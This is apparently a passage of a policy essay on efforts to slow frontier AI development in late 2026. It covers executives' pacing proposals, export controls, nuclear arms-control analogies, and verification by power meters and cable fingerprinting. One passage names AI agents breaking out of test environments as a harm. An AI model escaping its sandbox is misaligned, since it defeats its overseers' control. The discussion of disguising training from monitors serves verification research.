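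Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes a way for recruits to influence rival companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, scarce engineers have some of the power that customers have in other industries. He has an obvious interest in making this claim, because it justifies his company's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that applicants may name such a practice because they want to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits care about.

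Another explanation is political. The essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress had begun to see advantage in cracking down on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it disliked. The night the essay appeared, David Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Amodei published more detailed proposals after the election, which counts against the psyop charge. But the Democrats had won, so the companies still had reason to fear stricter rules.

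Commercial interest could also explain why the rivals agree. A company in the lead may want a speed limit that preserves its position, and a company that is behind may want time to catch up. The endorsements are therefore weaker evidence of the executives' fears than they seem.

Employees and scientists probably made it easier for the executives to speak, and Coxon certainly increased the political pressure on them. The evidence does not show that the executives would have stayed silent otherwise. Employees are not confident of their own influence. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic for a report published in November. Many employees thought the most powerful unreleased models could not be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Those with direct knowledge of the risks feared that the executives would put profit first.

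### The November proposals

On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists his main proposals as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government authority to block training or releases. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

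This last rule is the closest to a speed limit. Suppose a company builds a new model every six months and uses the previous one for much of the work. If all work stopped during a 90-day wait, each cycle would take nine months and progress would slow by a third. In practice, engineers could keep working with an older model, so the delay would be shorter. The rule would slow a company most when AI does most of the research, which is the situation Amodei fears.

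In his November essay he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that it can be built safely. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence, and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. These proposals are compatible, but they don't yet set a common rule that an inspector could check.

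Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. A law could largely avoid this problem by applying only to the biggest developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But exempting smaller developers would leave out small models that users can download and strip of their safeguards. VandeHei and Allen note that such models have long worried safety advocates.

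Two of Amodei's other positions make regulatory capture a less convincing motive. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, he says that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would normally oppose both.

Sacks has a stronger case when he questions who benefits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic has since gone public. Mowshowitz, who supports stronger rules, thinks that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to lead the field, and that the safety standard it sets is still "woefully inadequate". Someone can therefore sincerely warn of a danger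 that their own business increases.

Company scientists know the models best, but their warning is politically weaker because listeners can suspect them of exaggerating their product's power. The biologists of 1974 had much less to gain commercially. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trusted either the industry or the safety advocates who came from deep inside it. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October Washington was losing patience with the industry's leaders and had begun to see them as a political liability.

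### The pace in late 2026

VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Companies kept releasing models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google had released four models in seven weeks. OpenAI announced two more models the same month in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

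Capital spending is also rising. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) lists plans for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total of up to about $740 billion is about 80 percent more than the four companies spent in 2025.

These figures are not yet a fair test of the promises. Before September, companies had already ordered much of the equipment and had probably begun training the autumn's models. Frequent releases can also mean smaller improvements each time. A slowdown would first appear as delays in starting training, which outsiders can rarely see.

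Anthropic is the one AI company that has reported slowing its own work. Amodei disclosed in November that it had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. A company spokesperson told Mills that the pretraining delay was to allow for more security. If Anthropic starts a new generation every six months, six weeks is almost a quarter of a cycle, which is a substantial delay. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but did not say that they had. A delay at one company slows the race only if its rivals don't use the time to overtake it.

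Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead, which limits how far American companies could slow down together. He also hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public American ones. On that figure, the Americans could not gain a year without Chinese cooperation. Their true lead is probably longer, because they have much stronger unreleased models, and Amodei wants export controls to lengthen it.

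### What the government did in June

The US government had already shown that it could stop an AI company from selling its best products. On 12 June, more than six weeks before the employees' letter, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Officially, companies choose whether to show the government new models before release, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

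No letter from scientists or employees has had such an immediate effect. The 2023 signatories asked every laboratory to stop and none did, whereas one government department got a company to make a withdrawal it had not offered. Employees who want a slowdown may therefore achieve more by persuading officials than by persuading their own managers. The signatories of the July letter seem to have recognised this, since they addressed the US government.

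Officials may not use the power as the employees would like. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreign rivals, so a government can use them to win a race as easily as to slow one. A company ordered to withdraw a product can also still use the model internally and train its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills about holding back releases: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

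## Which conditions of nuclear restraint hold for AI

Officials who can order a company to withdraw a model will rarely order it to stop training if they expect a rival country to continue. Governments had the same worry about nuclear weapons and accepted limits only in favourable circumstances. Six conditions recur in the cases where scientists or churches seem to have helped.

| Condition | Nuclear cases | AI in late 2026 |
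|---|---|---|
| A harm people can measure in their own bodies | Strong for fallout, absent for missile defence | Weak |
| Few deciders | Two or three governments | Two main governments, but perhaps a dozen companies |
| Violations detectable from outside | Good for atmospheric tests, disputed for small underground ones | Promising for large training runs, poor for research |
| Low cost of restraint | Low in 1963 and 1972 | High for slower development, low for incident alerts |
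| Trusted access to leaders on both sides | Patchy in the 1960s, good under Gorbachev | Good for American companies, thin in Beijing |
| A political opening | Cuba in 1962, Gorbachev in 1985 | Talks have begun, but without a crisis behind them |

The test ban of 1963 came close to meeting all six conditions. The ABM Treaty succeeded without the first, since missile defences did not contaminate children's teeth as fallout from nuclear tests had. With so few successes, nobody can tell which conditions are essential. In the theory of trust dilemmas, detection and cost matter most because they determine whether a government can risk holding back.

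### Harm and cost

Scientists could show parents how much strontium-90 nuclear tests had put into their children, but there is no equivalent measurement of harm from AI. People may lose a job or have an account hacked because of AI, but it is hard to show that slower development would have spared them. The loss of control that many AI employees fear most hasn't happened on a large scale.

Even a measurable harm might not slow the race. After governments moved nuclear tests underground, fallout and public pressure both declined, but testing continued. Similarly, if voters' main complaint about AI were its effect on children, companies could restrict children's accounts and train the next model on schedule. Campaigners who want to slow the race need to point to a harm that gets worse as development speeds up. The closest example is AI agents breaking out of test environments, because a company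 in a hurry has less time to prevent it. But the public learns of these incidents mostly from the companies.

Restraint would also require a greater sacrifice than it did in 1963 or 1972, when governments gave up things they could largely do without. AI companies would be delaying their main product. Karpf notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. After telling investors this, a company will find it hard to explain a year's delay.

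If the nuclear pattern holds, the first agreements on AI will cover things that neither side much wants to do. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, first said this covered "any military decisions" but then spoke only of major operations, which is much narrower. The agreement extends a promise about nuclear weapons that Xi made with President Biden in 2024. Few generals want a machine to start a major operation on its own, so both sides give up little by agreeing.

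### Deciders and access

The number of decision-makers matters because each has to trust all the others. Three governments form three pairs of rivals, while eight companies form 28. Governments could simplify the problem by each regulating all the companies in its territory, which would leave the United States and China as the main parties.

The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they had agreed to set up a dialogue that would meet by November. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed the agreement and the planned channel for AI incidents in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two sides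 to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Unofficial contacts are older. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American R. David Edelman draws on seven years of Track II talks about AI and national security. These talks have produced no agreement, but that is no reason to dismiss them, because Pugwash took about as long to get from its first meeting to the American campaign against missile defence. They do seem to lack a participant with Velikhov's access to top leaders. Andrew Yao may be the nearest Chinese equivalent, but outsiders can't tell whether Xi takes his advice on slowing AI.

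### Racing companies

A nuclear weapons laboratory had one customer, the government, which also funded it and owned what it made. An AI company depends on investors, staff and customers, who can each make demands of it. Churches and scientists therefore have more people they can try to persuade than they had in the Cold War.

AI companies need enormous sums for data centres, so losing investors would hurt them more than it hurts the makers of nuclear weapons. Churches and their pension funds can sell their shares or propose resolutions at annual meetings. But these funds and churches own a small part of the market, and the founders of Meta and Alphabet hold special shares that carry most of the votes. Investors as a group also push companies to go faster. Karpf describes the present competition as a race for market share and investors' cash.

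Staff have more power because they are hard to replace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that the people able to advance the most capable models number in the thousands or tens of thousands. A network of scientists can reach many of them as colleagues, and some of them belong to churches. But staff don't always use their power to slow development. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which had a duty to the company's non-profit mission, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and Altman was back within five days. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a high price. The episode suggests that a board with the legal power to put safety first may be unable to use it when both staff and investors are opposed.

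A Catholic hospital system or university could refuse to buy from any company that doesn't allow independent safety tests. This would work best for conditions a buyer can check, such as whether an auditor has published a report. A buyer can't see what a company is training for future use.

Competition law could stop AI companies from slowing down together, even if churches or scientists persuaded them to. In the United States, rivals who agree to restrict what they produce may face prosecution or lawsuits, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Vatican could host a meeting at which AI companies promised to delay their models, but only the government could ensure that the promise was legal.

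Governments also regard the companies as national assets. Bessent called their technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The companies encourage this view. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said AI companies had a responsibility to put American national security first, and called access to advanced chips the most significant factor the United States could control. An American company that asks for restraint therefore has to show that restraint would not help China, and opponents may use the companies' arguments against a church that makes the same request.

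Only states can control chip exports, force companies to admit inspectors, exempt an agreement from competition law or bind a foreign rival. Churches and scientists can persuade employees, some customers and a few investors, and they can introduce experts from rival countries to one another. This influence is useful, but a company that yields to it has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

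### Verifying an AI agreement

Companies and governments would have more assurance of one another's restraint if they could check it. Nuclear inspectors relied on physical traces. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026) reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic expect AI to be harder to verify. Software leaves few traces, but the chips that run it fill large buildings and use a great deal of power, and only a handful of companies can make them.

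Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declare, and that nobody is hiding others. The working paper, which deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months, describes six sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
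- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each of the six ways to check compliance could eventually provide meaningful evidence without the others, so a cheat might have to defeat all six. States could use whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon. But Baker and colleagues thought in July 2025 that cheats could probably get around the chip features, interception devices and sensors until researchers made substantial progress.

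Work on power meters has since advanced. A company might declare that a data centre is only answering customers' questions while secretly using it to train a model. Training usually makes many chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips, with software that looks for this rhythm, caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise sometimes worked but needed almost twice as much computing. The extra computing would deter many cheats, though perhaps not a government that thought the race was nearly won. Opponents of an agreement would probably cite the disguise anyway, just as opponents of a complete nuclear test ban cited the theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion.

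*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check what enters and leaves a data centre. Taps on every cable would compute a hash of the data, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. An auditor could later demand any of the original data, and a secure facility would check it against the fingerprint and the rules without revealing it to the auditor's government. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, a very small sum for governments that say they want the option of slowing down.

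Limits on research are much harder to verify. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every group of chips that small. A limit on large training runs could therefore shift the race towards better algorithms, as the 1963 treaty shifted testing underground. But researchers need many more chips to confirm that some ideas work on a large scale, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the research.

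Scher proposes 28 measures, several of which depend on people's willingness to obey or report. He guesses that a treaty making the forbidden research illegal and shameful might reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does through a programme that has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers' families.

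Churches and scientists could contribute most to verification by supporting whistleblowers. In the 1990s Joseph Rotblat argued for what he called societal verification, in which citizens would have a right and a duty to report breaches of a nuclear disarmament treaty. Pugwash could promote the same duty among AI researchers, and churches could support those who lose their jobs for reporting breaches. But whistleblowing is riskier in China than in the United States, so the US government could rely on it less than the Chinese government could. It may also become less useful everywhere. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time an agreement comes into force, and replacing researchers would leave fewer people who could report breaches.

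AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues against sceptics who think that countries would reject any inspection that exposed trade secrets, and that the methods for protecting those secrets are not yet robust enough to stop a determined government from cheating. The sceptics describe the technology fairly, but how much secrecy a government will give up depends partly on how much it wants an agreement. The Soviet Union became much more open to foreign monitors once Gorbachev wanted a test ban.

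Another problem would remain even if inspectors caught every violation. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying that a model used less than a certain amount of computing doesn't show that the limit made anyone safer. Similarly, the nuclear powers kept designing warheads while mostly complying with the 1963 treaty.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, so scholars tend not to describe the whole AI competition as an arms race. AI is also intangible and mostly in private hands. It develops faster than institutions can respond, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

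Trained models are easy to copy, which is the most serious objection for anyone designing a treaty. Governments can control uranium partly because its radioactivity makes it easier to detect than chips. Once a company has published a model, people can copy and run it without the large data centre that trained it. An agreement that slowed the training of new models would not restrict those already in circulation.

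The point about Hiroshima is weaker than it looks, because agreeing that a technology is dangerous doesn't settle who should give it up first. In 1946, when the memory was fresh, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American monopoly, and both countries went on to build large nuclear arsenals.

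Hatz argues that the comparison is useful partly because such failures can show what won't work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is among the 43, conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's plan would keep the democracies ahead of China, so Chinese officials could easily see it as another Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, which suggests that Beijing may refuse limits until it has nearly caught up.

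Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. One such measure, the new channel for reporting AI incidents, could stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

### The case against slowing down

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous think slowing down would be more dangerous. If the United States held back and China did not, the Chinese government could end up with the most powerful systems, and the world would still face the risk of an accident. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei argued that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. A country with a comfortable lead has more room to be careful. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports him on this, since its leader takes fewer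 risks as the lead grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly notes that cooperation may not be necessary if the United States can protect its lead with chip controls and very strong security.

Slowing AI could also delay medical cures. Amodei wrote in September that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within a decade. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to some deaths that AI could have prevented.

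The best reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that accepts that China might keep racing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group argues that making the risk very small will require many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States can't make AI safe just by slowing down until its lead is gone, and it will probably need an agreement with China. The group would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

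Whether a pause is a good bet depends on the chance of a deal and on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a deal would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 5 percent, while a pause without a deal would raise the chance of a Chinese victory from 10 percent to 20 percent. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of a deal is above 40 percent. If it would be half as bad, the chance need only be above 25 percent. This calculation ignores any safety research that scientists complete during the pause, which would strengthen the case for pausing. The example shows why churches and scientists might matter, since both try to make a deal more likely and to reduce hostility between rivals.

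Gorbachev's testing moratorium is a discouraging precedent for pausing first, because the United States did not join it. Pausing was also less risky for him than it would be for an AI company, since the existing Soviet arsenal still deterred an attack, while a company that paused could lose its lead in months. China's aims may be more encouraging. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not trying to reach human-level AI. If so, they would have less to lose from a limit on the most advanced models. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do aim for human-level AI, and the government could change its mind if it saw the Americans getting close.

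The case against a long pause by one country is convincing. The case against a short delay that leaves the leader ahead is much weaker, as is the case against preparations for a joint slowdown, which have little downside even if China never agrees.

### What an accident or a diplomatic opening would change

A serious AI accident would probably do more than any encyclical or open letter to make governments consider limits. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a great shock can lead even rivals to cooperate quickly. After the Cuban crisis, however, the superpowers signed a treaty they had been discussing for years, and chose the version easiest to verify. If an AI accident happened before anyone had tested the power meters and cable taps in working data centres, governments would be more likely to settle for a narrow measure,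 such as a ban on whatever had caused the accident.

The accident's effect would also depend on whom people blamed. If both governments saw it as one that could have happened to either, a joint slowdown would become much more likely. If Americans blamed a Chinese model, or the Chinese blamed an American one, the accident could speed up the race. Scientists from both countries who already knew one another could help in the first few weeks by agreeing publicly on what had gone wrong. Religious leaders could discourage people from treating the accident as an act of war.

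Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which is the next chance for a diplomatic opening. Another general statement about human control would change little. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use the AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A joint trial of monitoring equipment at one American and one Chinese data centre would be a much stronger sign that the governments were serious, and it would give scientists an official role like the one they had at Geneva in 1958. If the dialogue produces no such trial by the end of 2027, Washington and Beijing will probably still be unable to check whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down, even if their leaders want to make one.
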